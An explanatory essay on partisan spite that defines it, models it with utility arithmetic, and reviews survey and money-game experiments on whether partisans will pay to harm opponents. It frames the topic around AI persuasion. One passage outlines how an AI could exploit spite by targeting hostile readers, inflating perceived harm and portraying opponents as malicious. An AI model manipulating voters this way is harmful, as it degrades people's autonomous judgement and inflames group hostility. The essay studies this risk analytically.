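# Partisan Spite and AI-Driven Manipulation

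## What is partisan spite, and how could an AI exploit it?

Partisan spite is the wish for supporters of an opposing political party to lose or suffer, for its own sake. Someone who feels it may give up money or time to harm the other side, even when their own side gains nothing. Economists have modelled spite in bargaining games since at least the 1990s, and political scientists have written extensively about hostility between parties. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can write political messages and argue with voters in a chat window, which raises the practical question of whether they could exploit spite more easily than hope, loyalty or concern for others.

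Current AI models are good at persuading people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which seven models from four companies outperformed real campaign advertisements. The experiments tested persuasion in general, and spite may have played no part in the results. Explaining how a model could exploit spite requires first separating it from several similar motives. A person's in-party is the party they identify with, and the out-party is the opposing one.

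### Spite and the motives that resemble it

A usable definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Nicolas Macé and colleagues. The center studies how conflict involving advanced AI could go badly wrong, and the authors worry about AI systems that become spiteful themselves. Their definition applies equally well to people: an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The word "intrinsically" carries the weight. Harm to the other person is the goal, and no further benefit has to follow. (An AI could exploit this motive in its readers without having it.)

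Macé and colleagues list three forms of spite. Generalized spite is a wish to frustrate other people, whoever they are, and they consider it rare in humans. Vengefulness is a wish to harm those who have done wrong, and they call it ubiquitous. Group-specific spite is directed at anyone who belongs to a certain group. They judge it more widespread than generalized spite and think it played a large part in historical genocides and war crimes. Partisan spite is group-specific, though it often starts from a grievance. A voter may want a particular senator to suffer for a broken promise, which is vengefulness. If the same voter also wants the millions who voted for that senator to suffer, that is group-specific spite.

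Many people want the out-party to lose for reasons other than spite. A homeowner may want the out-party's housing plan to fail out of self-interest, because it would lower the value of her house. She would be just as content if the plan passed and the price held. Another voter may fear that the out-party will take away his health insurance, and he would lose his reason for wanting the party beaten if it dropped the plan. A third may give generously to in-party causes and never to the other side's out of ordinary favouritism toward their own group, while wishing the other side no harm.

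Punishment meant to deter is harder to tell apart from spite, because both involve accepting a loss to hurt someone. Experimenters can separate them by varying whether punishment can earn the punisher a reputation for toughness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer; a rejection leaves both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) review an experiment in which 72 responders played ten rounds against changing opponents. In one condition, proposers knew nothing of the responder's past, so rejecting an offer could not build a reputation; in the other, they saw the responder's full history. Slightly more than 80% of responders held out for better offers when reputation was at stake, so people clearly understood the strategic value of punishing. Yet some also rejected low offers when they could gain nothing by it. Fehr and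 Schmidt interpret this as a taste for punishing greedy proposers, the same kind of preference as a taste for chocolate.

A 2019 review of research on revenge, which Macé and colleagues quote, also found that people setting a punishment focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it prevents the next one. In a brain-imaging study that Fehr and Schmidt describe, men who watched an unfair player receive a painful stimulus showed activity in a region associated with reward, and none in the regions associated with empathy. Women did not show the reward response. All of this evidence concerns reactions to people who had themselves behaved unfairly, so it supports vengefulness much better than it supports spite toward a whole party.

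### Putting a price on harm

A small piece of arithmetic makes the distinctions sharper. Suppose a person's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = own payoff + a × in-party payoff + b × out-party payoff

The numbers a and b measure how much the person values a dollar going to each party's supporters, compared with a dollar of their own. If b is positive, the person wishes the out-party well. If b is zero, they are indifferent to it. If b is negative, they are spiteful, because U rises when the out-party's payoff falls.

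An act might cost this person c, take h from the out-party and leave the in-party unaffected. The out-party term then changes by b × (−h), which is a gain when b is negative. The person therefore acts only if −b × h is greater than c. With b = −0.2 and h = $1, the gain is 20 cents, so this person would pay up to 20 cents to destroy one dollar belonging to the out-party.

The same arithmetic shows why spite is easy to confuse with loyalty. The table gives the most two people would pay for each of three acts.

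| Act | Loyal person (a = 0.2, b = 0) | Spiteful person (a = 0, b = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Give $1 to the in-party | 20 cents | nothing |
| Destroy $1 of the out-party's money | nothing | 20 cents |
| Move $1 from the out-party to the in-party | 20 cents | 20 cents |

An election mostly moves power from one party to the other, so we can't tell from a vote which of these two people cast it. We can tell them apart only by an act that hurts one party without helping the other.

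This formula simplifies models that economists have fitted to real choices. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, also makes utility a weighted sum of one's own payoff and an opponent's, and calls a player spiteful when the player's underlying coefficient is below zero. He first tried a fixed weight and it failed. To explain how often players rejected poor offers, he had to assume a good deal of spite, but players that spiteful would have made greedier offers than the real ones did. So he let the weight depend on what a player believes about the opponent:

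weight = (own coefficient + λ × opponent's believed coefficient) / (1 + λ)

Here λ measures how strongly people respond to the other person's perceived character. Levine's preferred values are λ = 0.45 and, for the middle group of players, an own coefficient of −0.22, which he inferred from anonymous bargaining, not from partisans. With these values, the formula implies that a player in the middle group would pay about 6 cents to cost an opponent a dollar if they believed the opponent was altruistic, and about 43 cents if they believed the opponent was one of the spiteful types.

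Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model ties ill will to relative position instead. People in the model envy those who have more and feel some altruism toward those who have less. This fits an experiment in which 23% of subjects cut the payoff of someone better off than themselves, but the model doesn't account for parties. A partisan with a fixed negative b, by contrast, would want to hurt even out-party supporters who are already poorer. Levine warns, however, that a linear formula suits only small stakes, so b = −0.2 doesn't imply that a person would pay $20,000 to destroy $100,000.

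The condition −b × h > c suggests several ways an AI could exploit spite. It could look for people whose b is already negative. It could raise h in their minds by persuading them that an act will hurt the other side badly, or keep c low by offering acts that take almost no effort. If sharing a post takes a cent's worth of effort and the reader imagines a dollar's worth of annoyance among opponents, b = −0.02 is enough. And if Levine is right that ill will follows beliefs about character, an AI could make b more negative by convincing the reader that the other side is malicious.

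A printed leaflet can attempt most of this too. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give three reasons to think that generative AI carries a different risk. It can adjust its approach to each reply, long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and people review very few of the exchanges. These are reasons to expect that a model could find out what moves a particular reader, but not that it would find spite.

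### Dislike and outrage are weaker than spite

Most studies of partisan hostility measure affective polarization rather than b. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and how warmly they feel toward the opposing one. The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the opposing party at 25 has a gap of 50. The gap could widen because people cool toward opponents or because they warm toward their own side, so researchers need to look at the two ratings separately.

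Even a rating of 0 for the out-party does not show spite. A person can find the other side unbearable and refuse to have dinner with them without being willing to pay a cent to harm them. Coldness may make spite more likely, but the thermometer does not measure willingness to harm.

Outrage is a little closer to spite. It is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish. But people may want to punish a wrong to stop it from happening again, and they can be outraged on behalf of victims they care about. Proof that outrage spreads quickly online would therefore be only indirect evidence about spite. Nearly every study in this area calls for the same caution, because experiments that let people pay to harm political opponents are much rarer than surveys that ask how people feel about those opponents.

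### When does an appeal to spite become manipulation?

An AI that exploits spite may not always be manipulating people, under the definitions El-Sayed and colleagues use. They define "persuasion" as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body.

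An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. It groups the main theories of manipulation by whether they emphasize bypassing or damaging reason, trickery, or pressure. Appeals to spite count as manipulation under some of these theories but not others. A message that openly invites readers to enjoy their opponents' defeat would not count under theories that require hidden influence. Under a trickery theory, it depends on whether the emotion suits the situation. A model that stirs up contempt by exaggerating what the opposing party did is then manipulating its reader, while an accurate account of a real outrage may be legitimate.

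The encyclopedia includes a proposal by the political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for fair democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept or emotions the persuader does not share. These conditions are a particular problem for AI, because a model that expresses contempt for Republicans on behalf of one client and for Democrats on behalf of the next can hardly meet them. A hired human copywriter might fail in the same way.

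An AI can exploit spite without manipulating anyone, although it will often do both. Suppose a voter wants the out-party to suffer, has thought about it, and stands by it. If a model truthfully tells this voter that a policy will make the out-party's supporters worse off, it has supplied a relevant fact. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition that is rational persuasion, though many people would still find it ugly.

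### What "more easily" has to mean

A campaign could ask for a $10 donation to a voter-registration drive in three ways. An appeal to threat describes what the reader's family could lose if the out-party wins. An appeal to hope describes what the town could do with the in-party in office, such as rebuild a school. An appeal to spite dwells on how bitterly the out-party's supporters would take a defeat. Researchers often group the threat and spite versions together as "negative" messages because both can name the same villains and sound equally angry. But they differ in what would satisfy the reader. A frightened reader is relieved once the danger passes, even if the out-party's supporters are happy, whereas a spiteful reader would still be bothered by their happiness.

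A motive comparison is an experiment that tests such messages against each other. Every message asks for the same act and gives the same facts, and only the motive it appeals to differs. The formula shows why the facts must match. Hope of an in-party gain g moves a person when a × g exceeds what they give up by acting, and spite over a harm h to opponents moves them when −b × h does. For someone with a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, hope is the stronger motive when g and h are equal. Spite becomes stronger only if the person believes that the harm to opponents is more than one and a half times the benefit to their own party. A model free to invent figures could create that belief in a sentence, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the false figures instead of the motive.

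The result also depends on which outcome is measured. A message can change what people believe, what they pay attention to, what they do, or how they feel about the out-party, and it may succeed on one of these but not another. A mocking post might draw thousands of comments without changing a single vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, measured belief and action separately. In the part on public policy, some participants talked to a model that was told to persuade them but given no instruction to manipulate, while others read one-sided information cards. Among people who started out on the opposite side, 46% switched after the conversation, against 31% after the cards. The gap was smaller for willingness to sign a petition, at 39% against 34%. For donating part of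 a cash bonus, the figures were 15% and 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was not about spite, but an evaluator who had measured only opinions would have overestimated what the conversations achieved.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative technique when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they did not. The extra manipulation did not detectably increase belief change, petition signing or donations. A model could likewise use contempt at every opportunity without having any more effect on people's beliefs or actions.

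To test the claim that an AI exploits spite "more easily" than positive motives, researchers must first specify the outcome, use the same model and audience, and put equal skill and effort into the hopeful and spiteful messages. They must also show that the spiteful message works because readers want opponents to suffer, for instance by showing that it works best on people who would pay to harm them. If the hopeful message does as well or better, the claim is false for that outcome, whatever the results for other outcomes.

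## Do partisans dislike the other party more than they like their own?

Americans have clearly grown colder toward the other party over the past half century, but researchers disagree about whether that dislike now outweighs loyalty to their own party. Much of the disagreement stems from how they measure the two. Political scientists use the term negative partisanship for political identity or choice driven more by dislike of the other party than by attachment to one's own. Many commentators think contempt for the other party is the main thing tying partisans to their own side. If so, an AI that stirred up that contempt could manipulate partisans more easily.

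### The American trend

The American National Election Studies (ANES), a national survey, has the longest record of feelings toward the parties, dating back to the 1960s. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* charts the ANES figures. Partisans gave their own party an average of 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while their average rating of the other party fell from 48.0, close to neutral, to 20.6.

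Changes in the survey account for some of that fall. People give harsher answers when they fill in a questionnaire alone than when they talk to an interviewer, and since 2012 ANES has collected many of its answers online. The political science site Good Authority separates the two methods in *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). In interviews, the average rating of the other party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Ratings in self-completed surveys were 6 to 8 points lower. Tyler and Iyengar (2024), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, also concluded that the mix of survey methods had exaggerated the trend, but that the growth in animus was real.

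ANES also changed its wording. Until 1982 it asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". Neither change can explain the five-point drop measured in interviews between 2016 and 2024.

Eli Finkel, a social psychologist, and 14 co-authors drew a stronger conclusion from the American record in *Political Sectarianism in America* (2020). In the words of Northwestern University's announcement, disdain for the opposing party outweighed affection for one's own "for the first time on record". Their method treats 50 degrees as neutral. "In-party love" is the number of degrees by which people rate their own party above 50, and "out-party hate" is the number by which they rate the other party below it. Applied to the Arizona averages, the method gives these results:

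| | 1978 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Own party's rating | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| Other party's rating | 48.0 | 20.6 |
| Gap (affective polarization) | 22.7 | 49.5 |
| In-party love | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| Out-party hate | 2.0 | 29.4 |
| Love minus hate | 18.7 | −9.3 |

Love minus hate equals the sum of the two party ratings minus 100, so hate is stronger when the ratings add up to less than 100. In the 2016 interviews, the other party scored 31. If people rated their own party near 70, the sum was about 101, and the two feelings were almost even. Subtracting 6 to 8 points to adjust for self-completed surveys would have made hate stronger, so the answer for 2016 could depend on whether people spoke to an interviewer or filled in the survey themselves. By 2024, the other party's interview rating was 26, so hate was stronger even without that adjustment if people still rated their own party near 70.

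### The same measure in twelve democracies

Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, applied Finkel's method to 143 elections held between 1961 and 2022. Because most of the countries have several large parties, they counted the party a respondent rated highest as the in-party and averaged the ratings of all the others, giving more weight to parties with more votes.

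They found that ratings of the in-party declined in 11 of the 12 countries, significantly so in Denmark, Germany, Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom. Ratings of the out-parties declined in nine, with statistically significant trends in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The out-party decline was steeper than the in-party decline in only five countries: Canada, Denmark, Italy, Sweden and the United States. The American pattern, in which partisans stayed warm toward their own side while their feelings toward the other collapsed, is therefore not the general one.

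The balance between love and hate nonetheless shifted toward hate in ten of the twelve countries. In recent elections it fell below zero in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. This shift may not mean that hatred spread, because the balance depends on the sum of the two ratings and falls when people cool toward either side. A voter who becomes disappointed with her own party moves toward "hate" on this measure even if she thinks no worse of her opponents. In Greece, for example, the decline in in-party ratings was significant and the decline in out-party ratings was not.

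Something similar happened to American Democrats after they lost the 2024 presidential election. According to Dartmouth's *Voters' Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* (2024), they viewed their own party 5% more negatively, while their feelings toward Republicans did not change. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva's measure would record this as a move toward out-party hate. When ratings of both parties fall by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, so Garzia and Ferreira da Silva can report more "hate" while accepting that citizens of most of these countries may be no more polarized than before.

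### Do partisans discriminate out of animus?

In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood looked for animus by asking participants which of two high-school seniors should win a scholarship. In the political version, one student had been president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans, and the researchers randomly varied their grades. About 80% of partisans picked the student from their own party. Even when the Republican student had better grades, a Democrat had only a 30% chance of choosing that student.

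The scholarship choice, like a vote, can't separate loyalty to one party from animus toward the other. Iyengar and Westwood therefore ran another experiment, in which 1,252 people divided $10 with a stranger. Some descriptions left out the stranger's party, which provided a neutral baseline. In one version, the stranger kept whatever he was given. Participants gave members of their own party 67 cents more than the baseline and opponents 63 cents less, so favouritism and animus were about equal. In another version, the researchers tripled whatever the participant gave, and the stranger could send some of it back. Participants then gave members of their own party only 30 cents more than the baseline, but still gave opponents 63 cents less.

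Iyengar and Westwood concluded that animosity toward opponents matters more than favouritism. That conclusion depends heavily on the second version, where distrust may explain part of the penalty, because a participant who merely expected opponents to keep the money would also have given them less. Giving an opponent less than a stranger is also milder than paying to take something away from him.

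### Asking partisans what their loyalty rests on

Another way to answer the question is to ask people why they support their party. Lee, Lelkes and colleagues (2022) did this in *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, which Good Authority describes in detail. In a 2016 survey, they asked partisans whether their partisanship rested on identifying with their own party or on not identifying with the other, and the first answer was more common. They also measured agreement with statements such as "When I talk about this party, I say 'we' instead of 'them'" for positive partisanship and "When people criticize this party, it makes me feel good" for negative. On these statements, 51% of respondents scored higher on positive partisanship, 35% scored higher on negative, and the rest scored the same on both. Results were similarly balanced in a token game in which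 participants could help their own team or also hurt the other.

Only "leaners", who call themselves independents but admit to leaning toward a party, stood out as negative partisans. The share of Americans who call themselves strong Democrats or Republicans rose from 24% in 1976 to 44% in 2020, which suggests that attachment to the parties isn't fading.

These findings conflict with Finkel's less than they seem to. Thermometer ratings measure how someone feels about a party, while Lee and colleagues' statements measure how that person's identity depends on it. A woman may detest the Republican Party and still be a Democrat mainly because her parents and her union were. Lee and colleagues found that thermometer ratings of the out-party correlated only weakly with their direct measures of partisan attachment.

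Averages can also hide what most people feel. Suppose seven partisans out of ten rate their own party at 80 and the other at 25, while the remaining three rate their own at 55 and the other at 0. Each of the seven likes their own party (30 degrees above the neutral 50) more than they dislike the other (25 below). But the ten together average 72.5 for their own party and 17.5 for the other, close to the American figures for 2024, so their average dislike exceeds their average liking by 10 degrees. A researcher who looked only at these averages would conclude that partisans dislike the other party more than they like their own, although the opposite is true of seven in ten.

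Researchers get different results from different samples even when they use similar ratings. In *A political spectrograph* (2026), a study of American political opinion, Democrats gave their own party about +20 and the Republican Party about −40, while Republicans gave their own party about +27 and the Democratic Party about −27. In a second sample, of volunteers and workers on an online task site, both Democrats and Republicans disliked the other party more than they liked their own.

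### What each kind of partisanship predicts

Whether partisans' opposition to the other party is larger than their attachment to their own matters little unless the two are separate feelings. Bankert (2020) tested whether they can be separated in *Negative and Positive Partisanship in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Elections*. She reworded an eight-statement scale of attachment to one's own party to measure opposition to the other party, then gave both versions to 887 partisans just before the 2016 election.

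The two traits are distinct but closely related. Their scores had a correlation of 0.58, so people high on one tended to be high on the other. About 64% scored high on both, and 22% scored high on one and low on the other. A model with two traits fitted the answers better than a model with one, though neither fitted well. On an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, the two-trait model reached 0.79 and the one-trait model 0.66.

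The two scores also predicted different outcomes. The table shows how each outcome changed as one score rose from its minimum to its maximum, with the other score and a set of personal characteristics held constant.

| Outcome | Attachment to own party | Opposition to other party |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the parties' goals are incompatible | no detectable change | clear increase |
| Political activity in 2016 (scale from 0 to 1) | rises from 0.15 to 0.35 | no detectable change |
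| Probability of voting for own party's candidate | rises from 0.62 to 0.95 | rises by about 0.10 |

People who strongly opposed the other party but felt weakly attached to their own were almost as likely to vote for their party's candidate as people with strong attachment and weak opposition. Among Republicans, both feelings predicted a vote for Donald Trump, but among Democrats only attachment predicted a vote for Hillary Clinton.

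These results suggest that a campaign seeking volunteers would do better to look for attachment than for hostility. But Iyengar and Krupenkin, in *The Strengthening of Partisan Affect* (2018), concluded that hostility toward the out-party had overtaken warmth toward one's own as a motive for taking part in politics. They relied on thermometers and candidate ratings. In Bankert's data, the opposition scale had a correlation of only −0.16 with thermometer ratings of the out-party, so the two studies were largely measuring different things under similar names. Mayer, in *How negative partisanship affects voting behavior in Europe*, found that negative partisanship raised turnout by about nine percentage points across 17 European party systems, so opposition may mobilize people in some places even if it did not in Bankert's sample. All this evidence comes from surveys, which can't show whether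 a message that strengthened either feeling would make people more active.

Strong supporters of a party are not always hostile to the other one. For *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, Bankert and Zingher (2026) surveyed about 850 partisans in August 2024 and measured hostility with thermometer ratings, judgements of opponents' character, and questions about keeping a social distance from them. The correlation between strength of partisanship and hostility was between 0.11 and 0.15, so strength accounted for only about 2% of the differences in hostility. In ANES data, the correlation with thermometer ratings rose from 0.14 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2024, which still accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people.

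Strong partisans rated the out-party at 20 degrees on average, leaners at 24 and weak partisans at 32. Leaners were colder than weak partisans, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that leaners are the real negative partisans. Among strong partisans, those with the most extreme ideology were 12 degrees colder than moderates, and those who attended religious services more than once a week were 16 degrees warmer than those who never went. Data on how strongly readers support their party would therefore not help an AI much in finding hostile ones.

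### What a cold rating leaves open

ANES tells respondents that a rating below 50 means they "don't care too much for that group", and Good Authority warns against interpreting such ratings as hatred. Bankert and Zingher's respondents rated opponents at 24 degrees on average, but they averaged only 0.36 on a social distance scale from 0 to 1. Many people who felt cold toward the other side were apparently willing to live or work alongside its supporters.

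Questions about how partisans feel when the other party loses an election come closer to measuring spite. In Bankert's survey, 31% of partisans said they always felt relieved when the out-party lost, and another 26% said they often did. But a voter who feared the out-party, without feeling spite toward it, would also be relieved.

Ratings also depend on whom respondents have in mind. Someone asked to rate "the Republican Party" may picture its leaders or activists rather than its ordinary supporters. Kingzette's *Who Do You Loathe?* asked a representative sample of Americans about the parties, their politicians and their ordinary members separately. Democrats rated ordinary Republicans 25% higher than the Republican Party and 28% higher than Republican politicians. Republicans rated ordinary Democrats 43% higher than the Democratic Party and 49% higher than Democratic politicians.

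Kingzette concludes that questions about parties vastly overstate animosity among ordinary Americans. But his percentages make the differences look large because the ratings start so low. If a party scores 26, a rating 25% higher is about 33 and a rating 43% higher is about 37, both still well below neutral. Still, asking about voters instead of parties can reverse the balance between love and hate. When respondents in *A political spectrograph* rated average voters, neither Democrats nor Republicans were more negative about the other side than positive about their own.

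Finally, respondents may not mean what they answer. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, compares them to sports fans who would give a rival team's supporters a zero even though a friend is among them. He calls this "cheerleading," because people use an answer that has no consequences to show support for their side. Cheerleading would make partisans look more hostile than they are, while politeness to an interviewer makes them look less hostile. Either could explain the 6-to-8-point difference between interviews and self-completed surveys, and the ratings alone can't show which answer is closer to what people feel.

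## Will people pay to harm the other side?

About a third of American partisans will harm an opponent when it costs them nothing, and many more will give up money to avoid helping the opposing party. Researchers know much less about how many would pay a significant amount to do harm. The evidence comes from games in which people divide, withhold or destroy money. Most of these games use real money, so a hostile choice has consequences, unlike a rating of zero on a feeling thermometer.

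### Strangers destroy each other's money

Some people harm strangers even when politics plays no part, and any measure of partisan spite has to allow for that. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Everyone first won money through bets. Two players in each group, chosen alphabetically by surname, could bet more in each round and also received a gift. They ended up with about £11 on average, while the other two had about £6. Each player could then pay to "burn" the others' money. Destroying one unit cost between 0.02 and 0.25 units, depending on the session, and nobody could gain anything by it.

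Most players (62.5%) burned other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Burning declined noticeably only at the highest price, 25 pence to destroy a pound. In the utility formula, someone who pays that price puts a weight below −0.25 on the other person's money.

But their motives were mixed. Most burners took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, and the disadvantaged players cared whether a rival had won the money or been given it. Zizzo and Oswald think the favoured players burned partly because they expected others to burn their money. Envy, resentment of an unfair advantage and expected retaliation could explain much of the burning without any general wish to harm. *Fear the evil eye* describes a similar experiment that weakens the retaliation explanation. Only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so nobody could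 both burn and lose money to another burner. Almost half the players still burned, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings.

### Harming an opponent for free

Mill and Morgan (2020), in *The Cost of a Divided America*, added politics. They recruited 3,535 American online workers who supported either Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, in four waves between 2016 and 2018 and a fifth in January 2021. Most participants learned which candidate their partner supported. They then made three decisions, each a choice among nine ways to allocate points. The table shows the two ends of each range.

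| Decision | Least harmful option | Most harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 for self, 100 for partner | 70 for self, 85 for partner |
| 2 | 70 for self, 100 for partner | 50 for self, 70 for partner |
| 3 | 100 for self, 100 for partner | 100 for self, 85 for partner |

No participant could gain points by choosing a more harmful option. In the first and third decisions, participants could harm their partner without losing points, so any b below zero was enough to make harm attractive. In the second, they had to give up 20 points to make the partner lose 30, which makes sense only if −b × 30 is greater than 20, that is, if b is below about −0.67. Mill and Morgan combined the three decisions into one score, so their main results do not show how many people gave up points to harm their partner.

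Mill and Morgan found that 47% of participants took something from a partner who supported the other candidate, and 41% took something from a partner who supported their own. Clinton voters accounted for the difference. They harmed fellow Clinton voters 35% of the time and Trump voters 47% of the time, while Trump voters harmed their partner about half the time, whichever candidate the partner supported. Mill and Morgan suggest two explanations, both conjectures. Clinton voters considered Trump voters much less moral than Trump voters considered them, and they may also have expected Trump voters to be spiteful and retaliated in advance.

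Participants' feelings toward the two sides differed much more than their behaviour. They felt 77% less warmth toward the other candidate's voters than toward their own side's, but were only 15% more likely to harm them (47% versus 41%). Each extra point of warmth toward the partner on a 0-to-10 scale lowered the chance of a harmful choice by about 1.4 percentage points among Clinton voters, but made almost no difference among Trump voters.

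The 41% rate of harm toward allies is high, but roughly in line with other experiments, for which Mill and Morgan report destruction rates between 9% and 40%. Mill and Morgan kept the stakes tiny to make any spite easy to detect. A point was worth a fifth of a cent, so the most anyone could take in one decision was 6 cents. Participants had also just competed in an auction, which may have left them feeling competitive.

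A more recent experiment used larger sums and found a much bigger partisan difference. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, devised what they call the nastiness game and ran it with 494 partisans two months before the 2024 election. Person A has $2.50 and can keep it or send it to Person B. If A sends it, B keeps the $2.50 and decides whether A receives $3.75 or nothing. B gains no money by choosing nothing, and A ends up $2.50 poorer than if A had kept the money. One in ten participants received real money for one of their decisions.

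When A was from their own party, 8.1% of participants left A with nothing, compared with 34.0% when A was an opponent. Participants treated partners of unknown affiliation about as well as members of their own party, so the gap came from hostility to opponents rather than favouritism. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike. In a repeat with about 1,000 new participants, 28.5% harmed an opponent, compared with 21.9% of those who had first watched a film about people befriending their political opposites.

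Many of the people who did harm thought it was right. Of those who left an opponent with nothing, 46% had said beforehand that they should send no money, the most extreme answer available. They were punishing an individual for belonging to a group. This looks like vengefulness, although that particular opponent had done them no harm and had trusted them with $2.50.

Participants also misjudged their opponents, expecting only 36% of them to pass on the $3.75 when 66% did. If Levine is right that people become more spiteful toward those they believe are spiteful, this mistake may have caused some of the harm.

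The partisan gap was 26 percentage points in this experiment but only 6 in Mill and Morgan's, and the reason is unclear. Fetchenhauer and colleagues had every participant face an ally, an opponent and a stranger in turn, which may have made party more prominent. Their game also offered an all-or-nothing choice instead of a menu of small deductions, and they ran it in a different election year.

### Refusing to help is not the same as harming

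Most of the experiments that seem to show widespread spite are about declining to help an opponent, which people treat very differently from harming one. Destroying an opponent's money leaves them worse off than before, whereas declining to give them money does not. The two are equivalent in the utility formula because either way the opponent ends up with a dollar less than they could have had.

*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, 2024) describes a simple experiment run just before the 2022 midterm elections. Participants chose between $1.50 each for themselves and a partner, or $1.80 for themselves and 30 cents for the partner. Fewer than 20% chose the selfish option when the partner was from their own party, 28% when they did not know the partner's party, and 40% when the partner was an opponent.

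That is clear discrimination, but it isn't evidence of spite. The selfish option is better for the chooser if

1.80 + 0.30b > 1.50 + 1.50b

which is true whenever b is below 0.25. A person who is merely indifferent to opponents would choose it. The other 60% gave up 30 cents so that an opponent could have $1.20 more, which by the same arithmetic means that they valued an opponent's dollar at 25 cents or more.

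*Divided We Unite* (Hahm, Hilpert and König, 2024), the largest study of this type, covered 29,827 people in 25 European democracies and found partisan discrimination in every country. Respondents divided ten imaginary tokens between themselves and another person whose party, religion, class and other traits varied at random. They gave supporters of other parties about one token less than supporters of their own, a larger reduction than for a different religion (0.43 tokens) or nationality (0.12).

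Hahm and colleagues also left out the other person's party in some rounds, so they could measure favouritism and hostility separately. Compared with those rounds, respondents gave their own party's supporters 0.52 tokens more and other parties' supporters 0.47 tokens less. Favouritism and hostility were therefore about equal, whereas Iyengar and Westwood had concluded that hostility mattered more in the United States. Respondents also gave more to supporters of their party's coalition partners in government (an estimated 3.72 tokens) than to supporters of other rival parties (3.43). Respondents could not take tokens away from anyone, so the 0.47 measures only how much they held back.

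### What three-quarters of Americans turned down

In 2015, for *The Economic Consequences of Partisanship in a Polarized Era*, McConnell, Margalit and colleagues offered a nationally representative sample of Americans a bonus for completing a survey. In the main version, respondents could take $3, or take $6 and have the researchers give $4 to the opposing party's national committee. The $3 was chosen by 75.4% of them. When the researchers raised the larger bonus to $9, about 71% still refused it.

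If people cared only about who received how much, these choices would reveal extreme spite. Taking the $3 is better only if

3 > 6 + 4b

so b must be below −0.75. In the $9 version it must be below −1.5, and a person with that b would happily spend $1.50 to destroy one dollar belonging to the other party. The table compares this with the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Choice made against an opponent | What it implies about b | Share who made it |
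|---|---|---|---|
| Robbett and colleagues | Take an extra 30 cents and leave the opponent $1.20 worse off | below 0.25 | 40% |
| Fetchenhauer and colleagues | Deny the opponent $3.75 for no gain | below 0 | 34% |
| McConnell and colleagues, $6 version | Give up $3 to deny the opposing party $4 | below −0.75 | 75% |
| McConnell and colleagues, $9 version | Give up $6 to deny the opposing party $4 | below −1.5 | 71% |

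Anyone who would pay $1.50 to destroy an opponent's dollar (b below −1.5) should also be willing to do harm for nothing (b below zero), so the first group should be smaller than the second. Yet the results imply that the first group is 71% of Americans and the second only a third. The samples and years differ, but it is hard to believe that so many people would pay that much to harm an opponent. Most of those who turned down the larger bonus must have had some other reason.

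Some of them probably disliked having conditions on the bonus. McConnell and colleagues made the same offer to people living on one side of the Mississippi River, with the $4 going to an association for states on the other side. 33.7% took the smaller bonus, though hardly anyone can feel much hatred toward people across the river. A general dislike of political giving explains less, since 85% of the 272 online workers in a follow-up accepted a larger bonus that came with a donation to their own party.

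Others may have refused out of loyalty rather than ill will, because money for the opposing party's campaigns hurts their own party. McConnell and colleagues ran another experiment in which offsetting donations went to both parties. They concluded that such practical concerns motivated some people, but that animus remained an important part of the explanation. Strong partisans refused the $6 offer more often (89.1%) than other partisans (68.5%).

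The recipient also differs between these experiments. In the first two rows of the table it is a person who votes for the other side, and in the last two it is a party committee whose purpose is to win elections. People are harsher toward a party than toward its voters, as they are in thermometer ratings.

### Hurting one's own side instead

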